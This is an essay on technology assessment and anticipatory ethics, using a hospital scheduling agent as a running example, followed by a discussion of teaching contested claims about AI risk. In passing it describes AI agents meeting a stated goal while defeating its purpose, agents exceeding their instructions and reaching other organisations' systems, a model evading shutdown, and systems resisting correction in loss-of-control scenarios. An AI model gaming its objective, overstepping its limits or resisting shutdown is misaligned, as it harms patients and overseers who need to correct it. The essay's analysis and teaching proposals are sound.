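Technology assessment began in the United States as advice to policymakers. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. In *Responsibility through Anticipation*, Urueña (2022) describes the early form, in which outside experts estimated a technology's likely effects and compared the costs with the benefits. The experts aimed to supply objective, value-free information and leave the decision to others.

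An expert of this kind would start with the clinic's figures. Suppose 600 patients are waiting and the clinic has 100 slots a week. Of these patients, 450 miss 5% of their appointments. The other 150, many of whom work irregular shifts or have no car, miss 20%. The agent finds it can raise attendance by putting those 150 last. If nobody new joins the list and the clinic doesn't rebook anyone, the results are as follows.

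| | Order of referral | Agent's order |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wasted slots, first four weeks | 35 | 20 |
| Expected wasted slots, all six weeks | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Average wait, all patients | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Average wait, the 450 | 3 weeks | 2.25 weeks |
| Average wait, the 150 | 3 weeks | 5.25 weeks |

After a month the managers would be delighted, although the agent would only have moved the waste to the end of the list. If new patients kept arriving, it could push the 150 patients back indefinitely. An expert who reported early attendance and the average wait would recommend the change. The harm is visible only when someone reports the two groups separately, and the decision to do so reflects a view about fairness. This is a good reason to doubt that an assessment can be value-free.

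Critics also objected that experts were leaving out the people affected. Collingridge's dilemma suggested another problem, that waiting for clear evidence could mean acting too late. In the mid-1980s, Dutch assessors developed constructive technology assessment, which brings developers, users and others into the discussion while the design can still change. In the early 2000s, David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed making assessment part of the research itself.

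At the hospital, a constructive assessment would bring the software developers together with receptionists, nurses and patients. A receptionist might point out that many of the 150 do turn up if someone offers them an evening slot. The expert would have missed this, because the records list missed appointments but not the reasons for them. But patients who struggle to reach the clinic will also struggle to reach a workshop, so the developers may hear mostly from people whom the system already serves well.

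### Brey's three levels

Many technologies are at a much earlier stage than the clinic's agent. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente, asks what ethicists can responsibly say about a technology still in research and development. He describes two options. Ethicists can discuss only the issues that almost any version of the technology will raise. For instance, people knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, whatever the reactor design. Or ethicists can forecast particular devices and uses, which brings up many more issues but also leads to more mistakes. Brey prefers forecasting, as long as the forecasts are reasonably reliable.

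His own method, anticipatory technology ethics, has three levels. A technology is a collection of related techniques, regardless of what people later build with them. An artifact is something they build, and an application is a particular use of it. The table applies the levels to the hospital.

| Level | What the analyst studies | One issue |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI agents in general | An agent can meet a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose |
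| Artifact | The scheduling agent | It needs access to patients' records |
| Application | Reordering this clinic's list | People with irregular shifts wait longer |

The levels help an analyst decide who should fix a problem. If another clinic used the same agent only to send reminders, the unfair waits would not arise, but the developers would still need to address the agent's access to records. The trouble with stated goals would also affect agents unrelated to hospitals.

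The analyst then needs forecasts of future devices and uses. Engineers can explain what present techniques do, but for forecasts Brey lists sources including trend analysis, simulations, existing technology assessments and the Delphi method, which consults experts from various fields. ETICA, a European project on emerging information technologies, collected predictions from government, academic and company texts, assuming that together they would be more reliable than any one of them. Brey objects that many of these texts used no proper forecasting method, and that someone should assess each prediction before relying on it. He is right, because ten suppliers repeating the same promise about scheduling software provide little more evidence than one.

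To identify ethical issues, the analyst compares the forecast with a list of values. Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed a checklist of nine issues, such as privacy, sustainability and justice. Brey thinks this list is too short because it omits values such as autonomy, dignity and informed consent. Even a longer list could miss something, so he also suggests exploring the moral intuitions of the analyst or of the people affected. Informed consent is a useful addition at the clinic, because patients who joined a queue did not agree to let software rank them by how likely they are to turn up.

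Evaluation comes after identification. ETICA ranked the issues and worked out how they relate to one another before recommending any rules. An analyst at the hospital might decide that delays for seriously ill patients matter more than privacy. The analyst would also see a conflict between the two that a checklist alone would miss, since the agent can't recognise who is seriously ill without reading patients' records.

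Brey's approach is particularly good at finding problems that nobody complains about. A patient who waits five weeks has no way of knowing that others wait two, so no scandal follows, and the difference might never come up in a workshop. Brey argues that important moral issues can stay hidden because a technology is complex or opaque, so ethicists shouldn't wait for a public controversy before looking for them.

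The forecasts are still the weak point. Brey (2017) acknowledges that people who study established technologies can reach better-informed judgments, because they have data on real products, uses and effects. Once the clinic has used the agent for a year, its records should therefore replace most of the analyst's predictions.

### Letting morality change

Brey's analyst judges future technology by today's values, which may be a mistake if the technology changes those values. *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding, 2011) distinguishes hard impacts, such as measurable effects on health and safety, from soft ones, such as changes in people's roles, norms and identities. The paper criticizes most methods for concentrating on hard impacts, and even the methods for soft impacts for ignoring how morality itself changes. 4TU, a federation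 of Dutch technical universities, adds on a project page that ordinary scenarios are unrealistic because they tend to describe societies without disputes.

A techno-moral scenario is a structured story that restores the disputes and the moral change. Brey describes it as a three-step method.

The first step is to describe present morality. At the clinic, most people probably accept that the sickest patients should go first, and that among equally sick patients, whoever has waited longest should go next. They also accept some exceptions, such as when a worried doctor phones to ask for an earlier slot. Missing an appointment is inconsiderate, but nobody thinks it makes a person less deserving of treatment. The description should also cover relevant law, such as the rules on discrimination and medical data.

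In the second step, the analyst introduces the technology and works out what people will argue about. Swierstra and Arie Rip had noticed that disputes about different new technologies follow similar patterns, which *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009) calls the "grammar" of such discussions. An analyst who knows these patterns can draft much of a dispute before it happens.

The dispute usually starts with a promise, which opponents can attack in three ways. The hospital's managers promise that the agent will waste fewer appointments. One critic replies that it only moves the waste to the end of the list. Another says that a late diagnosis does far more harm than an empty slot, and a third says that filling appointments was never the clinic's purpose.

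If this doesn't settle the matter, people turn to other kinds of argument. A patient claims a right to be seen in turn, and the managers answer that nobody has a right to a slot they will probably miss. Someone objects that the agent favours people with regular working hours, and the managers say that a fuller clinic will eventually shorten everyone's wait. Then somebody asks whether people want to live in a society where every missed appointment counts against them. The managers treat this as personal opinion and go back to the attendance figures.

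Both sides also use standard arguments about novelty. The managers first described the agent as a revolution, but now say that receptionists have always reordered the list, so there is nothing new to worry about. The critics can reply that if it is wrong for the agent to rank patients by reliability, perhaps receptionists should stop doing it too. Supporters predict that patients will get used to the agent, as people got used to in vitro fertilisation, while opponents predict a slippery slope in which the hospital ranks people by missed appointments this year and by smoking the next.

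The third step is to work out plausible ways the dispute could end. In one scenario, the hospital responds to complaints by allowing the agent to reorder only patients of equal urgency and capping waits at four weeks. Over the next decade, patients start to see a missed appointment as a serious fault, because everyone knows the agent keeps count, and they come to think of their turn as whatever place the agent gives them.

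In another version, newspapers report a delayed cancer diagnosis, and a regulator requires staff to approve every change to the list. The agent proposes hundreds of changes a day, so staff approve them without reading them. When another patient is harmed, a clerk is blamed for a decision they never really made.

An analyst with a fixed list of values would probably have missed the growing blame for missed appointments. In the second ending, a dispute produces a rule that sounds reassuring but makes things worse, a possibility the other methods are also likely to miss.

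Brey mainly objects that the method predicts which disputes people will have, when ethicists should ask which issues deserve attention. The public may argue about a misunderstanding and overlook a real injustice. At the clinic, people could spend months arguing about whether "a robot" refused to treat someone, and never find out about the 150. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses only scenarios. But a hospital also needs to know what people are likely to argue about, even when they are mistaken, so it makes sense to use both methods.

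Boenink and her co-authors wrote a scenario about how molecular medicine could change medical experiments on humans in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030. Most of that period has passed, so researchers could now compare the scenario with what happened. One comparison would be a start, though it wouldn't show how reliable such scenarios are.

### Checking whether a promise is plausible

A scenario is a waste of effort if it starts from a worthless promise. Nordmann and Rip had complained that ethicists trusted promises about nanotechnology too readily. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) responded in *Assessing Expectations* by dividing a promise into three claims: that the technology is feasible, that people will be able and willing to use it, and that the result is desirable.

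Suppose the supplier of the scheduling agent says the agent will cut missed appointments by a third and patients will welcome it. To check feasibility, the hospital could ask whether the figure comes from a working clinic with incomplete records or from a demonstration. To check usability, it could find out how many of its patients read text messages, and whether receptionists at other hospitals trust the agent or keep their own private lists. To check desirability, it would have to ask who wants fewer missed appointments and what they would give up for them.

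Lucivero and colleagues found that claims about feasibility are often quite futuristic, while claims about desirability often assume that people's wants will stay the same. The supplier might describe an agent of the 2030s and still assume that every patient wants the earliest possible slot. But if people had health monitors at home, many might prefer to come in only when something was wrong. The checks can therefore reveal a mismatch within a single promise. A scenario writer who accepted the promise would build that mismatch into the story.

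Predicted harms need the same checks as predicted benefits. A critic who says that the agent will shut poor patients out of the clinic also assumes that the software works as described and that the staff follow the order it sets. Receptionists who move people back up the list would prevent some of the harm and some of the benefit.

The checks depend on the judgment of the people who make them. As Urueña notes, Lucivero and colleagues call a statement plausible when it makes sense to a particular audience. That audience can find a false claim plausible or a true one implausible, and many people were wrong about what language models could learn to do. So a hospital should record why it found a claim implausible, so that it can reconsider when the reason no longer holds.

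### What studies of these methods have found

Scenarios have become popular in computing research. In *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues searched the digital library of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, for papers from January 2015 to January 2025. From 555 records, they kept 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. Forty of the 59 appeared between 2022 and 2024, and 21 were mainly about AI.

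Twenty-two papers mainly aimed to learn what users and other people affected by a technology needed or valued. Twelve helped marginalised groups to imagine technologies for themselves, ten tried to provoke ethical reflection, and five explored reactions to novel devices. Only ten tried to anticipate threats, so most of these researchers evidently don't use scenarios mainly to predict harm.

Barnett and colleagues also looked at how much influence participants had. In 21 papers, participants only gave feedback, for example by ranking options, and in 19 of those, experts alone had written the scenarios. Participants had at least an equal say in the whole process and its outcome in only five papers. This difference would matter at the hospital, where patients rating four scenarios written by the software supplier could say which one they disliked least but couldn't add one in which the clinic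 opens in the evening.

One of the 59 papers studied developers as they filled in a model card, a standard document that describes an AI model's purpose and limits. The developers thought about the ethics of their decisions but recorded only the ones they considered ethical. The hospital should remember this when it reads the supplier's documents.

The review describes how researchers use scenarios but includes very little on how well the scenarios work. Barnett and colleagues did not check whether any scenario came true or changed a decision. They also searched only one computing library, which leaves out most of the work by philosophers and futures studies specialists, including the Dutch scenarios.

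An experiment on healthcare AI gives more direct evidence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, asked 45 people to fill in a model card for an imagined health system, including its possible benefits and harms. One group began straight away. A second first read short stories, written by a language model, in which the system helped or harmed someone. A third explored such stories in a discussion with experts simulated by a language model.

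The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types. In the group without stories, 79% of the harms were of just three types: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. To compare the groups, the researchers calculated the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that fall into type *i*. The figure is easier to understand as 2^*H*, the number of equally common types that would give the same spread.

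| Group | Entropy (*H*) | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| Stories | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13.0 |

The answers about benefits followed the same pattern. The differences were large, and Zhao and colleagues found them statistically significant. But a wider range of answers is not necessarily better, since a group could cover all 17 types by naming harms that will never happen. The researchers did not test whether the extra harms were likely or serious. The stories may also have supplied some of the answers, in which case the range depends on who wrote the stories. The third group also had a long discussion, so part of its advantage may come from the extra time spent thinking.

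The sample was small and mostly technical, and the two people who sorted the harms agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That level of agreement is a serious weakness because the study's main result is a count of types of harm. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that stories help people think beyond the first harms that come to mind. People discussing the clinic's agent would probably start with privacy, and a story about a shift worker who keeps losing her place could lead them to consider the unfair waits.

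### Does anticipation fix one future in view?

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann doubts that better methods would solve the problem. He accepts that people should prepare for the unexpected. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power station, and learner drivers expect a child to run after a ball. Versions of these events have happened before, so preparing for them requires only knowledge of the world as it is. He calls such events the future in a trivial sense. The non-trivial future is a different world brought about by new technology, where people have different values, and he thinks nobody can anticipate it.

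He also denies that knowing more about the future makes people better prepared. He recalls an experiment in which physics students ran across a basketball court and tried to drop a ball so that it would bounce on a marked spot. Basketball players can do this without knowing the law of inertia, but many of the students, who did know it, let go directly above the spot, and the ball landed past it.

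Nordmann argues that trying to anticipate the non-trivial future does harm. Calling one scenario a "possible future" favors it over the alternatives, and people then only ask how to prevent it or prepare for it. They may also overlook what already exists. His example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers because they expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from. Finally, he argues that anticipation encourages the illusion that experts can control history, although many past plans for technology turned out differently.

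The hospital could easily make these mistakes. If the managers read the story about the newspaper scandal, they might spend a year preparing for bad publicity and fail to notice that their experienced receptionists are leaving. Nordmann prefers to treat an imagined world as a proposal. People can ask whether they would like a clinic run this way and compare it with other arrangements, without deciding whether it will happen.

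Urueña replies that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow, and distinguishes four kinds. People can predict what is likely, choose a target and plan how to reach or avoid it, explore several futures to widen the range of choices, or examine the assumptions and interests behind existing images of the future, as vision assessment does. Urueña thinks Nordmann's criticisms apply mainly to prediction, which advocates of responsible innovation also reject as a guide. Exploring several futures makes it harder to treat one of them as inevitable, and examining assumptions, which Nordmann himself favours, directs attention to the present.

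Part of this dispute is over the word "anticipation", which Urueña applies to some things that Nordmann recommends under other names. But Urueña's reply does not completely answer Nordmann, who objects to relying on any knowledge, however tentative, of what might happen in a different world. A techno-moral scenario needs some of that knowledge to judge which endings are plausible. Urueña concedes that planning towards a target can create an illusion of control and that exploration can still fix attention on certain futures. He says this depends on how people carry out the exercise, so someone has to study real cases.

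Writing several scenarios also doesn't help if they share an assumption. Both endings of the hospital story assume that the clinic keeps the agent. A simple remedy would be to add a third ending, in which the managers cancel the contract and hire another receptionist. This would meet Nordmann's objection better than a dozen more stories about the agent.

### Systems far more capable than today's

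The clinic's agent is well within the range of foreseeable technology. The methods are harder to apply to a system that runs the whole hospital, hires the staff, negotiates with the systems that run other hospitals, and does all this better than any manager could.

An expert assessor would have nothing to measure yet. Brey's technology level is the most reliable because it requires the fewest assumptions. Any system that people direct by stating a goal might meet the stated goal but defeat its purpose, as the clinic's agent did with attendance. This problem doesn't depend on the details of the design, just as nuclear reactors produce radioactive waste whatever their design. At the artifact and application levels, the analyst would soon be guessing, because such a general system could become almost anything.

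A scenario becomes less probable as it gets longer. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the steps before it, a five-step scenario has a 33% chance of coming true as told (0.8⁵), and a ten-step scenario has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). Yet the added detail probably makes the longer scenario more convincing to readers. A scenario about a very capable system needs many steps, so people should read it as an illustration of how events might connect, not as a forecast.

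Techno-moral scenarios are also hard to apply to such systems, because the third step assumes that people argue, institutions respond, and somebody can still change the technology. At the clinic, patients complained and the managers set a maximum wait. A system that resists correction would make this assumption false, and so might one that writes most of the arguments in the public debate. The method requires the story to end in a settlement, so a writer who follows it will leave out a permanent loss of control, the outcome that worries people most. One way to fix this would be to ask, after each event, whether people could still undo what they had done. The last point at which they could would then be the most important part of the scenario.

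Nordmann's distinction is more helpful here than he might expect. In 2026, AI agents went past their limits and into other organisations' computer systems, so a hospital that prepares for an agent to work around a restriction is, like the firefighters, preparing for something that has already happened elsewhere. It could switch the agent off for a day to see whether staff can still run the list, and it would learn something useful without having to imagine the 2040s.

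People can also judge a much more capable system as a proposal. They can decide whether they would want a hospital that no human understands, even if its patients did better, without forecasting whether one will exist. But nobody proposes extinction, so people have to ask whether it could happen. The feasibility check can't settle this, because engineers disagree and have no such system to test. The later steps of the loss-of-control argument should be marked "unknown".

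## How to teach contested claims about the future

A teacher who marks one step of an argument "unknown" still has to decide what to say when a student asks whether that step is true. Philosophers of education have debated such decisions since the 1980s, mostly about religion, evolution and sexual ethics. They call teaching "directive" if the teacher aims to persuade students that a claim is true or false. In open teaching, which most of them call "non-directive", the teacher presents reasons on several sides and lets students decide.

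### What to teach as controversial

In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed that teachers treat an issue as controversial when "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". Michael Hand defended this rule in 2008 as the epistemic criterion. A teacher who follows it persuades students of what is known, corrects what is known to be false, and leaves open what reasonable people can dispute on the evidence.

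Dearden argued against the behavioural criterion, a simpler rule that counts an issue as controversial whenever enough people disagree about it. As Anders and Shudak (2016) recount in *Criteria for Controversy*, he objected that even the shape of the Earth would become controversial if some people denied it. Students might then conclude that truth is whatever a group believes.

Another rival, the political criterion, is that teachers should take sides on a moral question only when the public values of a liberal democracy settle the answer. Hand replied that those values limit what a state may force people to do, and a teacher who offers reasons isn't forcing anyone. Anders and Shudak add that public values change. The public once condemned divorce, then argued about it, and now mostly accepts it, so teachers following the political criterion would have had to change their lesson twice. In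 *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) rejects the related view that teachers should direct students only within limits that all politically reasonable citizens could accept.

Hand's argument starts from the aim of making students rational. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, divides the argument into two parts. If a teacher stays neutral about a claim with compelling evidence, students learn that evidence doesn't settle anything. Persuading students of a claim that lacks such evidence is indoctrination, because something other than reasons must have persuaded them.

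Tillson thinks both parts fail. On neutrality, he endorses Warnick and Smith's objection that a maths teacher can withhold the answer to a problem without anyone concluding that it has no answer. On indoctrination, he argues that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable. A teacher could therefore give students good reasons for a disputed theory of how the dinosaurs died out without indoctrinating them.

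He still defends the criterion for "momentous" claims, where being wrong has serious consequences. He imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker with lung cancer asks his doctor why nobody told him, and the doctor replies, "you never asked". People who know something this important have a duty to pass it on.

The doctors in this example knew that smoking causes cancer, whereas a warning to students about extinction from AI would rest on a forecast. High stakes make it more important to share knowledge, but they don't make a forecast certain. A teacher would have a duty to pass on the evidence about AI systems and the fact that experts disagree about what that evidence implies.

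Hand also thinks schools should require the open study of religion because some religious claims have enough support to deserve serious consideration, make a practical difference to people's lives, and take particular skills to judge. Someone could argue for requiring the study of extinction from AI on the same grounds. This argument is weakest on practical difference, because a religious claim, if true, may affect how every student should live, while few students could do much about extinction. Far more claims also meet all three conditions than a university could fit into its required courses.

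Anders and Shudak propose a theoretic criterion: an issue is suitable if it matters in students' lives and experts dispute it. They point out that students can rarely weigh all the evidence themselves, so they have to rely on experts. For AI, it is hard to decide who the experts are, since neither machine learning researchers nor forecasters have a record of predicting extinctions. Anders and Shudak suggest checking whether an expert has adopted an assumption only to reach a desired conclusion. Students can do this without knowing much about AI.

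Gregory (2014) argues in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues* that teachers should guide how students inquire instead of persuading them of an answer. Tillson replies that this is too much to expect of a class. If students' discussion casts doubt on special relativity, the most likely explanation is that the physics was too hard for them. Similarly, a class's vote that extinction is impossible doesn't show whether it is. Gregory's approach suits questions of value better, because students don't need years of technical training to discuss them.

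In *Revisited* (2025), Hand surveys the objections to the epistemic criterion and still defends it. The criterion is the best starting point for claims about AI, as long as teachers apply it to one precise claim at a time. Most of the difficulty comes from treating "AI risk" as a single issue.

### Five claims

| Claim | How to teach it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring systems have discriminated | Directively | How often, and whether human recruiters are worse |
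| AI agents have exceeded their instructions | Directively | Why they do it, and how far it could go |
| AI could cause extinction this century | Openly | How likely it is |
| That risk outweighs present harms | Openly | How to compare them |
| People should slow AI development | Openly | Whether, how and by how much |

Amazon's recruiting tool marked down applicants from women's colleges. A teacher should state this as fact, correct a student who denies it, and show how people found out. *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator* (Standley, 2025) notes that philosophers of education have argued that a true belief without supporting reasons isn't enough. But students can reasonably dispute whether hiring software discriminates more than people do.

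The claim about agents is also settled, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published cases involving their own systems. The teacher needs to say that the agents "exceeded their instructions" rather than "rebelled," which implies a motive that the incident reports don't establish.

The claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction depends on what "could" means. If it means only that people can imagine extinction, the claim is true and hardly worth teaching. If it means that the chance is large enough to worry about, informed people disagree. Dearden distinguished four kinds of controversy, and this is the simplest, in which there isn't enough evidence to settle the matter. A teacher can still teach as fact that published estimates differ widely and that nobody has a tested method for choosing between them.

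Better evidence about AI would not settle whether the risk of extinction outweighs present harms. Two students could agree that the risk is 1% and still disagree, because one compares expected deaths and the other thinks a company owes more to people it has already harmed than to people it might harm. The question involves two kinds of dispute on Dearden's list, those over how much weight each consideration deserves and those over which considerations count at all. "Outweighs" is also vague, since it might mean that extinction would be worse or that preventing it deserves more money now.

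The debate over whether to slow AI development involves all of these disagreements, and often Dearden's fourth kind, in which people bring different outlooks to the whole subject. Someone who distrusts governments and someone who distrusts companies may read the same evidence and want different policies. A teacher should leave the decision to students but correct factual mistakes in their arguments, such as the claim that "AI has already killed millions."

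### False balance and the teacher's own view

Open teaching becomes misleading when the teacher presents the sides of a dispute as equally well supported and they are not. According to a book reviewed in Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy*, teachers should not stay neutral where the public is divided but experts largely agree, as on evolution and global warming. A teacher would make this mistake by holding a debate on whether hiring software has ever discriminated. Tillson adds that asking a question can itself create doubt. A teacher who asks a class whether the Holocaust happened suggests that it might not have.

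False balance is harder to notice in a debate about extinction. If half the class argues that AI will cause extinction this century and the other half argues that it won't, the format suggests that the chances are about even. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median estimate was only about 1 in 33, and the superforecasters' was about 1 in 263. It would be fairer to debate whether the risk is large enough to justify a particular precaution. The teacher should also mention that some people who study the subject give much higher estimates and others reject such estimates altogether.

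Students may also adopt the teacher's view because the teacher grades them. Hand defines directive teaching by what the teacher intends, but Tillson argues that this isn't enough, because a teacher can influence students without meaning to. His examples are nodding at one answer, raising an eyebrow at another, and saying "we believe" instead of "I believe". What a teacher marks wrong is a better test of whether the teaching is directive. A teacher may mark down the claim that "no agent has ever exceeded its instructions", but not the claim that "the risk of extinction is negligible" if the student has argued for it well.

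Teachers don't have to hide what they think. Warnick and Smith recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher defends a position but tells students to "think carefully about why we might be wrong". Tillson worries that students will then hear every claim presented with the same degree of confidence. He says it would be absurd to teach the claim that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs in the same way as the claim that dinosaurs existed. On contested claims about AI, a sensible compromise is for students to write down their own answers first. The teacher can then give an opinion, explain it and name a well-informed person who disagrees.

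Informal accounts by people who have taught AI risk to philosophy students are encouraging, but they are anecdotes, and neither of the two described here measures what students learned. One lecturer included the subject in an introductory course, asked students to treat it as a thought experiment, and found that believers and doubters both had plenty to say. The same lecturer felt a moral duty to teach it, which could easily have influenced both the lessons and the account of them. When a lecturer posted the reading list for a semester-long course on AI risk, a reader objected that nearly all the required texts came from one side.

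### What classroom studies have measured

The best-known classroom exercise in this area is based on *Black Mirror*, a television series about what might go wrong if present technology went a step further. Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, designed it. Small groups choose an issue, such as algorithmic bias, imagine how the technology might develop, decide who it would harm, and write a short pitch for an episode. According to Mozilla's *The Black Mirror Writers' Room*, participants then consider what people could do now, through regulation, design or social change, to avoid that future. Fiesler calls this step the "Light Mirror".

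For *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (2022), Klassen and Fiesler interviewed 12 university instructors who had used this exercise or a similar one. In one group's story, an autistic applicant who doesn't make eye contact fails an AI job interview and can never get work again. In another, a medical app replaces human diagnosis and then fails to recognise a pandemic. Instructors found the exercise fun and engaging, and one contrasted it with a required engineering ethics class that students considered "pretty dry".

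They also described problems. Some instructors with little training in ethics found the discussion intimidating to lead. The exercise depended on students knowing the series, and one instructor worried about those who had seen little science fiction in English. None of the instructors' examples involved race, although several involved class or gender.

The interviews show how the exercise works, but they are weak evidence that students learn from it. Klassen and Fiesler recruited participants through social media and a public list of people who had used the exercise, so instructors who disliked it were probably less likely to take part. They asked instructors for their impressions and did not test students.

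Fiesler's aims for the exercise are modest. In an article for How We Get to Next, she writes that computer scientists objected to writing about the possible harms of their research because it would require speculation. She agrees that it would, and thinks students should practise speculating for that reason. But Boing Boing (2018) quotes her as saying that people shouldn't be designing regulation for technology that may never arrive, which is a sensible limit for most classes.

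Teachers can also use the series to steer students towards a particular attitude. *Black Mirror Pedagogy*, for example, presents dystopian stories as a way to develop "technoskeptical imaginations". Scepticism about technology is often justified, but students who write only about harms get no practice at recognising when a fear is unfounded. In workshops run by Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026), however, participants used the exercise both to criticise existing systems and to imagine better ones.

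In *How to Teach Computer Ethics with Science Fiction*, Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei describe a whole course that uses fiction in this way, which they had taught four times at the University of Kentucky and once at the University of Illinois at Chicago. They want to teach students how to think rather than what to think. Many students arrive as utilitarians without realising it, and apply the theory carelessly. When asked whether a factory should replace its workers with robots, they may count the benefits to owners and customers but forget the workers. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei argue that fiction helps because readers become involved with the characters but have no interests of their own to protect.

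They cite full enrolments, high teaching evaluations and favourable comments as evidence of success. These show that students liked the course. They acknowledge that a harder test is whether students apply ethics at work, since a student could score 100% on the exam and then ignore ethics on the job.

Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, offer shorter case studies for technical courses, including one on Skynet. They describe the singularity as probably unlikely but with extremely high stakes, and advise teachers to compare theories of duty, consequences and character without ranking them. This advice suits teaching that leaves contested questions open, because a student who knows only one theory will tend to treat a disagreement about values as an error in reasoning.

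*The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-credit AI literacy course at the University of Texas at Austin. 788 people signed up, including 132 undergraduates taking it for credit. At the end, about 150 participants rated ten of their abilities on a five-point scale, both as they remembered them before the course and as they were now. Average ratings rose for all ten, by between 0.97 and 1.37 points. The increase was 1.19 for evaluating news stories about AI and 1.03 for telling AI science from science fiction.

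These gains probably exaggerate what people learned. Fewer than one in five of those who signed up answered the survey, and most who did were undergraduates for whom it counted towards their grade. People who have finished a course may also underestimate what they knew beforehand, because they expect to have improved. Biswas and colleagues had no comparison group and did not test whether participants could tell science from fiction.

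The university then expanded the course to three credits, with weekly discussions and longer assignments. In a second paper, *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society*, Xu, Procko and colleagues (2025) surveyed 206 students who completed the expanded course. The students rated the importance of the lecture videos at 4.15 out of 5, and about 30% named parts of the live discussion sessions as a best feature. Only 7 students withdrew. Like the earlier survey, this one measures satisfaction much better than learning.

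Students may be less concerned about AI risks when a described application raises them than when the risks are named, and teachers could try to narrow this gap. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, mostly graduate students in technology subjects at one American university. Participants rated their concern about twelve named risks, such as privacy and bias, at an average of 3.70 out of 5. The average fell to 2.98 (also given in the paper as 3.10) when they rated ten applications of AI whose descriptions did not name the risks. For privacy, concern fell from 3.98 to 3.14 when the question described a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits.

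Yu and colleagues conclude that students recognise risks better when someone names them. That may be right, but asking about a risk in general is not equivalent to asking about a particular product. A student can worry a lot about privacy and reasonably think that one smart-home assistant isn't very dangerous. The survey also had no questions about extinction or loss of control, and it didn't test any teaching. Yu and colleagues' practical suggestion that students practise finding risks nobody has labelled for them is still a good one.

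### Does the teaching improve reasoning or only raise concern?

Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) say in *AI Governance in Higher Education* that the field lacks robust evidence about which teaching methods work. The evaluations from Texas and Colorado, for example, did not test students' reasoning. Concern is easier to produce than better reasoning. Five headlines were enough to increase it in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and a lecture on extinction could have a similar effect without helping students judge the evidence.

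A teacher could use a short test before and after the module to check whether students have become better judges of arguments or only more worried. Students would read two arguments for the same worrying conclusion, one sound and one with an obvious gap, and rate each from 1 to 5. Suppose the class starts by giving both a 3. If both ratings rise to 4, the teaching has made students more worried without improving their judgement. If the sound argument rises to 4 and the flawed one falls to 2, they have learned to tell the difference. The test should include a similar pair of reassuring arguments, so that students can't do well simply by becoming more sceptical of warnings. Two groups taking the module in different terms would provide a comparison.

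None of these classroom studies measured distress either, but Klassen and Fiesler's interviews suggest a possible source. One instructor said that students' stories focused heavily on work and expressed "anxiety about whether things will get any better for them". For these students, a session on automation might be more upsetting than one on extinction. Another instructor valued the chance for very stressed students to joke, so a class on a frightening subject doesn't have to frighten them.

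In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The researchers argue that people avoid reminders of death and become defensive when they encounter them. But they wanted to mobilise people to demand regulation, and a message that fails to do that can still inform people. They also did not study students, who have weeks to think about a subject and a teacher to question. At most, the result gives teachers a reason not to assume that a student who dismisses the risk of extinction has considered the argument and rejected it.

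A teacher can take some easy precautions, such as announcing the topic in advance, offering a different case to anyone who asks, and leaving time at the end of each session to discuss what people can do. The aim is for students' concern to match the evidence, some of which is worrying, so a teacher should not try to prevent all worry.

### A module in three sessions

The module below is an untested proposal. It takes three 75-minute sessions and moves from claims the teacher can correct to decisions students have to make themselves.

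In the first session, students sort claims by evidence. Each group gets ten cards and labels each one a documented harm, a demonstrated tendency or a projected harm. The cards might include claims that a recruiting tool marked down applicants from women's colleges, that a model evaded a shutdown in a laboratory, and that AI could cause extinction this century. Two cards should describe an ordinary product without naming any risk, so that students have to look for one. Another should describe a predicted benefit, such as a new antibiotic, because claims about benefits also need evidence.

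The teacher then goes through the answers and corrects mistakes, which makes this the most directive session. Some cards, such as those about job loss, will cause disagreement even among people who know the facts. Each group finishes by rewriting one projected claim so that somebody could check it. "AI will put most junior programmers out of work" might become "by the end of 2030, half as many people under 25 will work as programmers in this country as in 2025". Students will notice that the new version omits the cause, and that adding one makes the claim much harder to check.

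The second session uses Fiesler's exercise with an extra stage, in which groups criticize one another's scenarios. Suppose one group imagines a university that uses an AI agent to manage its hardship fund and tells it to reduce the number of unresolved applications. The agent starts closing applications when students are slow to send documents. Complaints go to the same agent, which closes those too. The university moves its experienced staff to other work, and when a mistake during exams stops all payments, nobody knows how to restart them.

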